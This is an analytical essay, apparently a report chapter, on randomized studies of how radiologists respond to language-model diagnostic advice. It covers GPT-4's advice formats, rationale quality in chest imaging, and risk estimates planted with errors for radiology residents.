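Researchers sometimes ask whether people find a model's feedback helpful, which is much easier to measure than whether they learn from it. In *Evaluating Generative AI as an Educational Tool for Radiology Resident Report Drafting* (2025), four breast radiologists and four residents checked 100 pairs of reports for three kinds of error. They then saw GPT-4o's assessments and explanations and marked each assessment as helpful or not. Those ratings don't measure whether a resident would make fewer errors in the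 next report.

Researchers could measure learning by randomly assigning residents to train with or without a chatbot, then testing both groups on new scans without chatbots. The test should include their written descriptions as well as their diagnoses. If residents who use chatbots get less practice at working out which details matter, their descriptions may improve more slowly, and they will get worse advice from chatbots as a result.

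## A randomized test of three ways to present the advice

The Munich and South Korean readers received a model's suggestions as a ranked list. A chatbot can also name a single diagnosis or argue for one at length, depending on how the doctor words the request. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form of the advice matters. The study randomly assigned 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to four groups. One group worked without advice. The other three received GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, as five diagnoses ranked by likelihood, or as step-by-step reasoning (a chain-of-thought explanation).

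All four groups diagnosed the same 20 cases from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each case, the radiologists saw one or two CT or MRI images and a description of about 55 words. The quiz is multiple choice, but the radiologists typed a diagnosis in their own words. GPT-4 had received the same images and text, so its advice did not depend on how well a radiologist could describe a scan.

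The journal article dates the experiment to November 2025, but *The Effect of Medical Explanations From Large Language Models on Diagnostic Decisions*, a preprint by the same team, reported the same results in March 2025, so the experiment must have taken place by then. The version of GPT-4 used in the experiment dates from February 2024.

### Three answers about one patient

One patient was a 59-year-old woman with a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for several years. Scans showed a mass in the eye socket, many masses in the liver, swollen lymph nodes and abnormal areas in the spine. Surgeons removed the eye to relieve her symptoms and obtain tissue. She had uveal melanoma, a cancer that starts in the pigmented layer of the eye.

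Spitzer and colleagues print what GPT-4 wrote about her in each format. When the prompt asked only for a diagnosis, GPT-4 went through the findings and concluded that she had metastatic cancer, probably from the right eye and "possibly from a choroidal melanoma", a type of uveal melanoma.

When prompted for a list with explanations, GPT-4 put metastatic carcinoma first and suggested that the mass in the eye socket could itself have spread from elsewhere. It put lymphoma second, followed by noncancerous inflammation of the eye socket, sarcoma and sarcoidosis, and gave a sentence on why each was less likely. The list did not include melanoma.

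When the prompt asked for a step-by-step explanation, GPT-4 opened with a diagnosis of metastatic melanoma of the eye and gave six points to support it. One point was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the description included no results from the tissue that surgeons had taken. A careful reader could catch that mistake and still agree with the diagnosis.

The formats therefore differed in more than the amount of reasoning. The list was the longest, averaging 209 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step reasoning and 63 for the single diagnosis. Even the single diagnosis came with some reasons in this case, though answers in that format usually did little more than repeat the description. This woman's diagnosis also varied between formats, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the presentation from that of the advice itself.

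### The gain from step-by-step reasoning

The gains in the table are differences in diagnostic accuracy from the 24 radiologists who had no advice.

| Form of advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) |
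| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. It amounted to two to three more correct diagnoses per 20 patients, compared with one more for the single diagnosis and half a diagnosis more for the list. The reasoning group also scored 9.7 points higher than the list group and 7.2 points higher than the single-diagnosis group, though the second difference is less certain because its confidence interval extends down to 0.3 points.

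Radiologists who read cases from their own specialty gained 13.0 points from the step-by-step reasoning, about as much as the whole group, whereas specialists in the Munich study gained little from GPT-4.1's suggestions. The radiologists in this experiment may have had more room to improve because they had only one or two images and a few sentences to work from.

The cases were public, so GPT-4 might have been trained on them. To check, the researchers gave it the beginnings of the case descriptions and found that its continuations barely resembled the originals. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 had memorized the descriptions, but it could still have learned which diagnosis goes with a well-known image. Memorized answers would inflate the measured benefit of advice over no advice more than the differences between the advice formats.

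Radiologists rated the three forms of advice about equally helpful, so their ratings gave little indication of which form worked best, as with the boxes and look-alike cases in Prinster and Mahmood's experiment. According to LMU Munich's *Medical diagnoses* (2026), Stefan Feuerriegel, who led the study, concludes that people use such systems much more effectively if they ask for the reasoning as well as the answer.

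### Following right and wrong advice

Spitzer and colleagues attribute the result to how easily a radiologist can evaluate each form of advice. She can check the claims in step-by-step reasoning against the scan and what she knows, so she can accept good suggestions and reject bad ones. They argue that a list of five diseases seems to cover all the possibilities and discourages her from thinking of others.

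The researchers' main evidence is how often radiologists in each group followed GPT-4, meaning that they gave the same diagnosis as the model. When GPT-4 gave a list, the radiologist's diagnosis had to match the first entry. The researchers also judged whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, separately from its diagnosis.

| GPT-4's diagnosis | GPT-4's explanation | Followed, one diagnosis | Followed, ranked list | Followed, step-by-step reasoning |
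|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 25.0% | 63.3% | No cases |
| Wrong | Wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

The list group followed wrong advice more than twice as often as the reasoning group, which fits the researchers' account that checkable reasoning protects radiologists from mistakes. But the single-diagnosis group had the least reasoning to check and rejected wrong advice just as often as the reasoning group did. Under that account, the single-diagnosis group should have followed wrong advice more often.

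The reasoning group's advantage over the single-diagnosis group seems to have come mostly from correct advice. GPT-4 was right about one more patient in the step-by-step format, and radiologists accepted its correct diagnoses slightly more often. Showing the reasoning may therefore have helped by making good advice more convincing rather than by exposing errors.

Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning accepted a correct diagnosis about equally often whether the explanation was right or wrong. Based on the published percentages, about half of GPT-4's 16 correct diagnoses in this format came with a flawed explanation. Some radiologists may have noticed the flaws and agreed with the diagnosis anyway, as they reasonably could in the melanoma case. Others may have looked mainly at the conclusion. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the correctness of the explanation had only a limited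 effect on whether radiologists followed the advice.

The rates also don't show how often GPT-4 changed a radiologist's mind, because the radiologists gave only one answer per case. A radiologist who would have written "metastatic carcinoma" without any advice still counts as having followed it. Comparing the rates with those of the group that got no advice can correct for this. If 40% of unaided radiologists made the same mistake as GPT-4 and 65% of those who saw its advice did, the advice would account for about 25 of the 65 percentage points.

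### Why GPT-4 alone did better

GPT-4 alone scored higher than every group of radiologists, if a list of diagnoses counts as correct whenever it contains the right one. Radiologists in the reasoning group would have scored 80% by copying every GPT-4 answer. They scored lower, even though they rejected about 70% of its wrong suggestions.

The reasoning group rejected about 8% of GPT-4's right diagnoses, which lost each radiologist a little over one correct answer in 20 cases. To match GPT-4's 80%, they had to make up for that by finding the right diagnosis themselves in the four cases it got wrong. They rejected its advice in nearly three of those four on average, but since they finished below 80%, they must have found the right diagnosis in fewer than one and a half. On difficult cases, radiologists may recognize that a suggestion is wrong but have no better diagnosis to replace it.

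Other trials have found a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on using language models for second opinions, summarizes two randomized trials, one on managing patients and one on diagnosis. In both, doctors with AI help did better than doctors with conventional resources but did not clearly outperform the model alone.

This doesn't mean radiologists should copy a chatbot, since a model's score on quiz cases does not show how well it would perform on a full examination. Copying would also pass all of GPT-4's errors on to the patient.

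### A handful of wrong suggestions

The rates at which radiologists followed wrong advice come from very few cases. GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong for five patients in the single-diagnosis format and four in the step-by-step format. In the list format, its first entry was wrong for seven. The published percentages for the list format fit four wrong cases better than seven, so the researchers may have counted a list as wrong only if it left out the right diagnosis.

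With so few cases, one plausible wrong suggestion can change the result considerably. Metastatic carcinoma, for example, was a fairly natural mistake in a woman with masses throughout her body. If the wrong suggestions in the step-by-step format happened to be less plausible, radiologists would have rejected them more often for reasons unrelated to the format. Recruiting more radiologists would not solve this problem, because they would all judge the same few suggestions.

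The difference in GPT-4's accuracy could also explain much of the difference between the groups. GPT-4's main suggestion was right for 16 patients in the step-by-step format, 15 in the single-diagnosis format and 13 in the list. If radiologists in every group reached the right diagnosis in 92% of cases when that suggestion was right and 30% when it was wrong, the groups would score 79.6%, 76.5% and 70.3%, even though the format had no effect on how they used the advice.

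On these assumptions, the reasoning group would lead the list group by 9.3 points, close to the observed 9.7. It would lead the single-diagnosis group by 3.1 points, less than half of the observed 7.2. The calculation somewhat undervalues the list, which had the right diagnosis in second place for three of the seven patients. If radiologists chose it in 60% of those cases, the calculated lead over the list group would shrink to about five points, leaving roughly half of the observed difference for the format to explain.

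GPT-4's higher accuracy with step-by-step reasoning could be partly luck. The model got one more answer right out of 20, a difference chance could easily produce, and the researchers ran it at a setting that adds some randomness to its answers. In another run, it might have been more accurate when giving a single diagnosis.

One way Spitzer and colleagues tried to allow for these differences was to use a statistical model that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right. The odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high in the reasoning group as in the single-diagnosis group, and 2.8 times as high as in the list group. But the paper normally counts a list as right if any of its five entries is right. By that rule, the list and the reasoning were equally accurate, so an adjustment based on it would not remove the disadvantage of having the right diagnosis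 in second place.

They also separately analyzed the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were either right in all three formats or wrong in all three. In these cases, the reasoning group no longer did better than the list group. Radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the single diagnosis and 77.6% without advice. These percentages are consistent with there being eight such cases.

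This is weak evidence against step-by-step reasoning. The scores are so high that GPT-4 was almost certainly right in all eight cases, so these cases can't show whether reasoning helps a radiologist notice a mistake. Spitzer and colleagues also point out that this selection removes the cases where the advice made the most difference. The eight cases do suggest that the format matters little when the advice is right. The argument for reasoning then rests on the other 12 cases, where the formats differed in the quality of the advice as well as its presentation.

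A cleaner experiment would present the same diagnosis in every format. One radiologist would see "metastatic carcinoma" on its own, another at the top of a list, and a third as the conclusion of a step-by-step argument. Other cases would present a correct diagnosis in the same three ways. Any difference in how often radiologists followed the advice could then come only from the presentation.

The groups were also small, and some of the difference between them may reflect the people in them. Of the 156 radiologists who agreed to take part, 42 did not finish and 11 failed an attention check. If one format led less patient radiologists to quit, those who remained would no longer be comparable with the other groups. After the researchers adjusted for experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the reasoning group still showed a gain of 15.1 points over no advice.

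### The illusion of a complete list

The idea that a list can seem complete comes from research that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978 on fault trees, diagrams that branch into the possible causes of a failure. If a diagram shows five reasons why a car might not start but leaves out the ignition, a person may check all five and give too little thought to other causes. Spitzer and colleagues argue that this illusion of completeness grows with the number of options, so five diagnoses would produce a stronger illusion than two or three.

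In the melanoma case, a radiologist might compare the five diseases on the list, decide that metastatic carcinoma fits best and stop there. Without the list, the patient's long-blind eye might have led her to consider a tumor that started there. This would be an omission error, like missing an unmarked cancer on a mammogram, except that the list also gives her five other diseases to consider.

The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. A list that seems complete should keep radiologists within its five entries, but the table shows how often they chose the first one. A better test would use cases where all five entries were wrong and count how often radiologists gave a diagnosis that wasn't on the list. If the list creates an illusion of completeness, they should do so less often than radiologists who saw a single wrong diagnosis, and even less often as the list gets longer.

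Radiologists may also have found the list persuasive because it included reasons to doubt the alternatives. In the melanoma case, GPT-4 called metastatic carcinoma the "best fit" and gave a reason to doubt each of the other four diseases. Spitzer and colleagues write that the lists gave no explicit reasoning for their entries, but the printed example includes reasoning for each one. These reasons may make a radiologist feel that the first entry was fairly compared with the others. A single diagnosis offers no such comparison, which might be why radiologists rejected it more readily when it was wrong.

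Lists are still more likely to contain the right diagnosis. When Wang and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 for three possible diagnoses instead of one, it covered every correct diagnosis for 97.6% of brain MRI reports, up from 87.1%. Neuroradiologists in the South Korean study seem to have used Claude's list well, as a reminder of diseases they had not considered. They could submit three diagnoses, while the radiologists in this experiment were asked for one. A list may therefore be more helpful for writing a differential diagnosis than for choosing a single disease.

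Spitzer and colleagues suggest that lists could become more useful as models become more accurate. Radiologists who followed the first entry would then make fewer mistakes. But if they considered only the listed diagnoses, they would still struggle to notice the rare patient whose disease was missing from the list.

### Whether the reasoning is the real reason

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge evidence that models' explanations can be unfaithful, which makes them of little use for checking how a model reasoned. This seems to conflict with their view that radiologists benefit from checking the reasoning.

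GPT-4's step-by-step answer about the melanoma shows how such a gap can arise. A language model writes its answer in order, and each word depends on the words before it, so reasoning can influence the diagnosis if it comes first. Here GPT-4 named the diagnosis and then listed the six points, so the written points justify the diagnosis but cannot have produced it, although similar information may have influenced the model before it wrote anything. Oddly, the single-diagnosis answer for the same patient began with the findings and ended with the diagnosis.

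All six points also rely on findings in the written description, so they don't show whether GPT-4 used the images at all. Lotfinia and colleagues found that models can give the right answer about an X-ray without relying on it, and a fluent explanation might not reveal this.

An explanation can help a radiologist even if it doesn't reflect how the model reached its diagnosis, because she can check its claims about the patient and the disease. If GPT-4's explanation for diagnosing an abscess is a smooth ring of contrast uptake, she can look for the ring and consider whether an abscess would produce it. Similarly, a radiologist who recognizes a disease at a glance may find the reasons for it afterwards, and a colleague can still judge whether they are good ones.

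Checking a chatbot's stated reasons is much less effective when they are all true. The chatbot that suggested multiple sclerosis for the woman with a harmless brain growth gave only true reasons. To catch the error, a radiologist would have to notice that the explanation omitted the bubble-like appearance of the nodules, which points to a different diagnosis.

People seem bad at noticing what an explanation leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed 800 online participants an AI model's verdict on a moral situation and its reasoning, then asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants reported an error in 69.0% of cases when the reasoning contradicted itself and 66.3% when it included an invented detail, but only 39.4% when a necessary step was missing. They also reported errors in 15.5% of explanations that had none, so some of their correct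 answers about explanations with missing steps were probably guesses.

Participants who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more and notice fewer errors, and confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 40%. The participants were not doctors, and they were judging moral questions, which often have no agreed answer. Radiologists know far more about their subject and might notice more errors. But the participants were asked directly to look for an error, whereas a radiologist has to remember to look.

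Written explanations looked less helpful in some other experiments with doctors than in this one. *AI Consilium* cites a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the suggested diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors. In a chest imaging study covered by AuntMinnie, better rationales made readers more likely to accept both right and wrong suggestions. *Fool Me Once?* (2024) compared written explanations with heatmaps when the AI was sometimes wrong, and found that clinicians relied too heavily on the written explanations.

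The length of the reasoning may also matter. The step-by-step explanations in this experiment averaged fewer than 200 words, but newer models can write much longer ones. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how people look for errors in such reasoning, found it too long and repetitive, and several could not trace the conclusion back to its premises. A radiologist with a full list of patients might read only the first and last lines, and come away with little more than a single diagnosis and the impression that it had been carefully worked out.

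## Well-argued wrong diagnoses in chest imaging

Spitzer and colleagues compared different forms of advice, but explanations in the same form can also differ greatly in how convincing they are. A team at Seoul National University Hospital studied that difference in chest imaging and published the results in *Radiology* in August 2026. (AuntMinnie names Jiyoung Song as the team's leader, while RT Medical's *What Keeps Radiologists From Trusting Bad AI Advice* (2026) names Taehee Lee.) Readers were more likely to accept a model's diagnosis when it came with a better rationale, whether the diagnosis was right or wrong.

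### Two advisers of very different accuracy

Ten readers diagnosed 100 patients from chest X-rays, CT, MRI or PET, which uses a radioactive tracer. The cases dated from 2018 to 2020 and came from Weekly Case, a teaching platform of the Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology. Readers chose each diagnosis from a set of options, and the case's author had determined the right one. They worked alone in the first session. In the second, they saw a suggested diagnosis and a rationale from one of two randomly assigned setups.

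GPT-5 was right in 76% of cases when it received structured patient information and a radiologist's written summary of the key findings. The older GPT-4o, which received the same patient information and the original images with no description, was right in only 27%.

An inaccurate model is useful in an experiment like this because it gives readers many wrong suggestions to respond to. GPT-5 was wrong for 24 patients and GPT-4o for 73, whereas in Spitzer's experiment GPT-4 was wrong for at most seven in any format. If five readers saw each setup for every patient, as the team's published examples suggest, there were about 485 responses to wrong suggestions and 515 to right ones. The models also made these mistakes themselves and gave reasons for them, whereas the mammography experiments used altered ratings.

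Each rationale had a quality score from 1 to 5. News coverage of the study omits the scoring criteria and who applied them, but a rationale for a wrong diagnosis could score highly, so the scale did not simply measure whether the model was right.

### A tumor and a fungal infection

One patient, a 50-year-old woman with a lump at the front of her chest wall, had a solitary fibrous tumor of the pleura, a usually benign growth in the lining around the lungs. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, an aggressive cancer of soft tissue. Its rationale, which scored 4, described a well-defined nodule on CT that extended across the pleura and the space between the ribs, with strong but uneven contrast uptake. Four of the five readers accepted the suggestion.

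The rationale may have described the scan accurately. A solitary fibrous tumor can also be well defined and take up contrast unevenly, so a reader could confirm each feature and still reach the wrong diagnosis. To catch the mistake, she would have to consider which other tumors look like this, and the rationale gave her little reason to do so.

The other published example involves a 61-year-old man with diabetes who had a cough and shortness of breath. The model correctly suggested mucormycosis, a dangerous fungal infection. Its rationale scored 5 and combined fast-growing cavities with a "reversed halo", a ring of dense lung tissue around a hazier center. Three of the five readers had chosen a wrong diagnosis on their own, but all five chose mucormycosis after seeing the suggestion.

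The team reports a 100% acceptance rate for this patient, which includes the two readers who were right from the start. "Accepting" a suggestion here therefore means ending up with the same answer as the model, whether or not the reader changed her mind. For the man with mucormycosis, there were three corrections. For the woman with the chest tumor, the example does not show how many of the four readers had chosen synovial sarcoma unaided and how many gave up the right diagnosis because of the model.

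### What the odds ratios mean

The main results are odds ratios, and all four in the table are statistically significant.

| Factor | Outcome | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Better rationale | Reader rejects a correct suggestion | 0.79 |
| Better rationale | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 1.71 |
| More expert reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.54 |
| More confident reader | Reader accepts a wrong suggestion | 0.80 |

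The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. An odds ratio is the number by which a factor multiplies those odds, so a ratio above 1 means the event becomes more likely and a ratio below 1 means less likely.

If readers accepted 30% of wrong suggestions that came with a mediocre rationale, the odds of acceptance would be 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 1.71 would give 0.73, an acceptance rate of about 42%. The 30% is an assumption for illustration, not a result from Seoul.

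A summary accompanying RT Medical's article says accepted wrong answers increased by 71%, but that figure is the increase in the odds of acceptance. If readers start out accepting 30% of wrong suggestions, that share rises by 12 percentage points, or about 41%. If the odds ratio applies to each point on the quality scale, as is usual for such scores, a rationale two points better would raise acceptance from 30% to about 56%.

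If readers reject 30% of correct suggestions that have a mediocre rationale, the same calculation with an odds ratio of 0.79 gives a rejection rate of about 25% for those with a better one. Better rationales would then lead readers to accept about five more of every 100 correct suggestions and 12 more of every 100 wrong ones.

Better rationales can still improve accuracy overall, because rejecting a correct diagnosis reduces accuracy more than accepting a wrong one. A reader who rejects the correct diagnosis is certain to be wrong, while a reader who accepts a wrong one might otherwise have chosen another wrong diagnosis. If half of the readers who reject a wrong suggestion go on to find the right answer, the 12 extra acceptances mean about six fewer correct answers, and better rationales help overall if the model is right more than about 57% of the time.

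On these assumptions, better rationales would add about two correct answers per 100 cases if the model were as accurate as GPT-5, but would lose about three if it were as inaccurate as GPT-4o. The exact numbers depend on the invented starting rates, but a well-written explanation clearly helps more when the model is usually right. A doctor consulting a chatbot about an unusual scan seldom knows whether that is the case.

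### Was it the rationale that persuaded them?

The researchers scored the rationales the models wrote and checked whether the scores were related to the readers' answers. They did not assign strong and weak rationales to the same diagnosis, so other differences between the suggestions could explain at least part of the result.

Some wrong diagnoses are more plausible than others. Synovial sarcoma is a reasonable suggestion for a chest wall mass, so a model can easily argue well for it, and a radiologist may well think of it without help. If the model had suggested pneumonia, its rationale would probably have been worse and almost nobody would have agreed. Rationale quality would then correlate with acceptance even if no reader had looked at the rationale.

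The researchers could check this using the unaided session. If many readers chose synovial sarcoma in that session, the diagnosis was tempting even without advice. The researchers could compare rationales for wrong diagnoses that were equally popular in that session, or count only readers who initially disagreed with the model. Even then, some readers may have had the model's diagnosis as their second choice and needed little persuasion.

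The same problem affects the correct suggestions. Findings that help the model write a good rationale, such as a clear reversed halo and fast-growing cavities, also give the reader good reasons to accept the diagnosis. Some readers might have recognized mucormycosis on a second look without any advice.

The GPT-5 and GPT-4o setups differed in input and accuracy as well as in model. Readers may have come to trust the model if most of its suggestions were sensible, and to ignore it if most were poor. If GPT-5 also wrote better rationales, an effect of this trust could be mistaken for an effect of rationale quality.

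In an invented example, readers accept half of GPT-5's wrong suggestions and a quarter of GPT-4o's, regardless of the rationale. Of the wrong suggestions, 20 of GPT-5's 24 have a good rationale, compared with only 20 of GPT-4o's 73. Combining the two setups would show readers accepting about 38% of the wrong suggestions with a good rationale and 27% of those with a poor one, although the rationales had no effect. Comparing good and poor rationales within each setup would avoid this error.

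Some evidence suggests that accuracy alone can change how readers respond. In an earlier experiment at Seoul National University, 30 readers looked for lung cancers on chest X-rays with the help of conventional AI software (described in Imaging Technology News, 2023). Highly accurate software made them more willing to accept its suggestions. The later study adjusted its main analysis for several factors, which may have reduced this problem, but it is hard to adjust for how trustworthy an adviser seems or how plausible a particular wrong diagnosis looks.

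GPT-5's rationales also drew on findings that a radiologist had written down for it. If GPT-5 wrote the rationale about mucormycosis, a radiologist had probably already noticed the reversed halo. A reader who had missed the halo would then learn of it from that radiologist, through the model, and would be right to change her answer. A better rationale may sometimes contain more information about the patient as well as a more convincing argument.

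For the same reason, the study doesn't reliably show how much a written description improves a model's accuracy. AuntMinnie credits the experts' descriptions with raising accuracy from 27% to 76%, but the setup with descriptions also used a newer model, GPT-5 instead of GPT-4o. In the thoracic study published in May, where Gemini 3.0 Pro worked from either descriptions or images, the descriptions added only about 8 to 15 percentage points. The cases and models were different, but the newer model probably accounts for a good part of the 49-point gap.

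It also matters who scored the rationales. Readers who have just accepted a diagnosis may rate the argument for it more favorably, so their scores could be a result of persuasion. Scores from independent experts would avoid that problem but may not reflect what impresses readers, since a specialist might mark down a rationale for an error that a resident never notices.

Even experiments that assign explanations can fail to separate their effect from other influences. In Prinster and Mahmood's chest X-ray study, the researchers chose the type of explanation, but according to RSNA's *AI Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, the boxes drawn on the images were more precise when the simulated AI's stated confidence was 80% to 94% than when it was 65% to 79%. A reader who seemed to respond to a precise box might have been responding to the stated confidence.

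Persuasion probably explains part of the Seoul result. Park and colleagues found that confident wording made people less likely to report errors in a model's reasoning, and radiologists are unlikely to be entirely immune. But the plausibility of the diagnosis and trust in the more accurate model would both tend to inflate the odds ratio of 1.71. Strengthening a weak rationale for the same wrong diagnosis would probably persuade fewer radiologists than that figure implies.

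### The protection that expertise gives

Readers with more expertise were much less likely to accept wrong suggestions. With an odds ratio of 0.54, an expert would accept about 28% of the well-argued mistakes in the illustration above, compared with 42% for a less expert reader. That is slightly below the 30% assumed for a less expert reader who sees a mediocre rationale, so expertise would roughly offset the effect of the better argument.

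Experts are more likely to know the right diagnosis before they see the model's, so this does not necessarily mean that they are better at spotting flaws in an argument. Someone who is sure that a mass is a solitary fibrous tumor can reject synovial sarcoma without reading the reasons for it. The patient benefits either way. But on a scan that the expert finds difficult, she would have only her skill at judging the argument to keep her from being misled.

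The team also measured "adequate interaction" with the model, which presumably meant accepting its correct suggestions and rejecting its wrong ones. Reader expertise had an odds ratio of 2.06 for this outcome. By that definition, a very good radiologist who ignored the model would still score well, because her own answers would usually match its correct suggestions and differ from its wrong ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence of skill in using a chatbot than it appears.

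The model's confidence had an even higher odds ratio, 3.82, but the two figures are not directly comparable because an odds ratio depends on the size of the step it describes. Moving from low to high expertise is one step, while confidence might be measured as a percentage, on a five-point scale or in some other way. The same problem applies to the reader's own confidence. If 0.80 is the odds ratio for each point on a rating scale, a reader three points more confident would have about the same protection as an expert.

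Among experts, the model's confidence was less strongly linked to adequate interaction. RT Medical suggests that specialists already have a hypothesis and are not impressed by emphasis. Experts may also have handled most suggestions well regardless of the model's confidence, which would have left less room for confidence to matter.

A confident reader may reject a wrong suggestion because she is right or because she rarely changes her mind. If she rarely changes her mind, she would also reject correct suggestions. The odds ratio of 0.80 covers only wrong suggestions, so it cannot show whether confidence helped readers overall.

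RT Medical recommends that radiologists write down their own diagnosis before they consult a model, arguing that this preserves their confidence. That is sensible, and it also creates a record of any changed diagnosis. But the Seoul study did not test whether answering first helps, because every reader gave an unaided answer before seeing the model's. In Milan, radiologists who rated a mammogram before seeing altered advice still followed that advice in about a third of readings.

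The article also advises against giving such models indiscriminately to trainees working outside their area of knowledge. Trainees seem most vulnerable to a well-argued mistake. But the neurology and neurosurgery residents in Munich gained more from GPT-4.1 than anyone else. Keeping the model from them would have prevented some errors and caused many more. Whether the restriction makes sense depends on how accurate the model is on that kind of scan and whether a specialist will check the trainee's conclusion.

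### Why reasons can both help and mislead

In the Seoul study, better reasons led to more mistakes. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists did best when they saw step-by-step reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, a summary of that experiment, concludes that this format supported more appropriate reliance on the model. The two findings are compatible because the Seoul researchers compared reasons of different quality, while Spitzer compared different formats.

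Spitzer's team compared formats that varied in how much reasoning they gave, so their results cannot show whether a strong argument for a wrong diagnosis is more dangerous than a weak one in the same format. The Seoul study gave a rationale with every suggestion and compared good rationales with poor ones. We cannot tell from it whether readers would have done better with no rationale.

When a chatbot gives reasons for a diagnosis, the reader can check them. Weak reasons can help the reader catch a wrong diagnosis that might have seemed acceptable on its own, but strong ones can make the same diagnosis harder to reject. The average effect of showing reasons therefore depends on how many of the model's wrong diagnoses come with weak arguments.

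Suppose readers accept 30% of wrong diagnoses when they see no reasons. When they see reasons, suppose they accept 20% of the poorly argued wrong diagnoses and 42% of the well-argued ones, which is about the gap that a two-point difference on the Seoul scale would produce. If 70% of the wrong diagnoses are poorly argued, readers who see the reasons accept about 27% of all wrong diagnoses, so the reasons help slightly. If 70% are well argued, they accept about 35%, so the reasons do harm.

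The findings also conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over a single diagnosis came mostly from cases where the advice was correct. That fits the Seoul finding that better rationales make readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion.

A true explanation is not necessarily more convincing than a false one. In Spitzer's experiment, radiologists were, if anything, less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis when the explanation was correct, although there were very few such cases. A true description of the scan may help a reader see that the diagnosis does not fit, whereas an invented finding can make it seem to fit.

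Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes but give stronger arguments for the ones they make. Under the same assumptions, a model that is wrong in 40 of 100 cases, mostly with weak arguments, would lead readers to accept about 11 wrong diagnoses. A model that is wrong in 20 cases, mostly with strong arguments, would lead them to accept about seven. Patients would be better off with the second model, even though each of its mistakes would be harder for a radiologist to catch.

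## Trials that planted errors in a chatbot's advice

The wrong diagnoses in the Seoul study were the models' own mistakes, so they appeared only in cases that a model had misdiagnosed. Researchers who plant errors can pair the same case with both right and wrong advice. A team in Turkey has done this with language-model advice to radiology residents, and a team in Pakistan has done it with advice to general physicians.

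### Wrong risk estimates in Ankara

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. ChatGPT-4 Turbo wrote five benign, five intermediate and five malignant cases on request, and two radiologists edited them and agreed on the correct category and next step for each.

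Every case had two versions. In one, the AI's estimate fitted the report. In the other, the estimate differed from that figure by 33 to 80 percentage points (median 41), and a short interpretation repeated the mistake. Each resident saw only one version of a case, and half the estimates they saw were wrong. The residents assigned a BI-RADS category, chose between annual screening, short-term follow-up, more imaging and biopsy, and rated their confidence in the AI's estimate from 1 to 5.

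Ten of the residents were in their first three years of training. The other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a rotation in breast imaging. Each percentage in the table comes from 75 answers.

| Residents | Right category, fitting estimate | Right category, wrong estimate | Right next step, fitting estimate | Right next step, wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1 to 3 | 57.3% | 38.7% | 77.3% | 45.3% |
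| Years 4 and 5 | 88.0% | 85.3% | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The wrong estimates hardly affected the senior residents. The most worrying result among the juniors was in malignant cases, where they chose the right next step in 23 of 25 answers when the estimate was suitably high, but in 12 of 25 when it was too low.

The AI probably contributed to the 23 correct answers as well. In the same cases, with the same high estimates, the juniors assigned the right category only 11 times out of 25, so they often chose the right next step for a lesion they had misclassified. Because no resident judged a case without an estimate, the 44-point gap combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. If the juniors would have chosen correctly in 70% of malignant cases on their own, the help and the harm each account for 22 points.

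The juniors did have some doubts about the wrong estimates. Their median confidence fell from 4 for fitting estimates to 3 for wrong ones, while the seniors' fell from 5 to 1. A first-year resident may suspect that an estimate is wrong but not trust her own judgement enough to overrule it.

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues also argue that residents who classify a lesion correctly may still defer to the AI when deciding what to do about it. They report that, with wrong estimates, residents who had chosen the right category followed the AI to the wrong next step 19.4% of the time, whereas they chose the wrong category but the right next step in only 4.3% of evaluations. These figures don't fit the paper's totals. With wrong estimates, residents chose the right next step 101 times and the right category 93 times, so they must have combined a wrong category with the right next step more often than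 the reverse. Wrong estimates did lower accuracy more for the next step (by 16.7 points) than for the category (by 10.7), but the proposed explanation needs better evidence.

### What invented cases leave out

A case that a model writes to illustrate cancer is likely to be a clear example, with few of the stray or contradictory findings in a real report. A senior resident who reads a textbook description of a malignant lump beside a risk estimate of 20% can see that something is wrong. The seniors might have been misled more often by the planted errors if the findings had been ambiguous. The right answers also depend on the opinion of two radiologists, because an invented patient has no tissue sample to confirm the diagnosis.

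The residents saw no images, so they could not check the AI's estimate by looking at the lesion. They answered through an online form without supervision and may have looked things up or taken longer than they would at work. The advice was a number with a brief interpretation, so it was more like the suggested ratings in Dratsch's mammography experiment than a conversation with a chatbot.

With ten residents in each group, the study cannot separate the effect of the breast rotation from that of extra years of training. It also does not show that the seniors were better at judging AI advice, because they may have already known the answer, as the specialists in Seoul often may have.

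### Altered diagnoses in Pakistan

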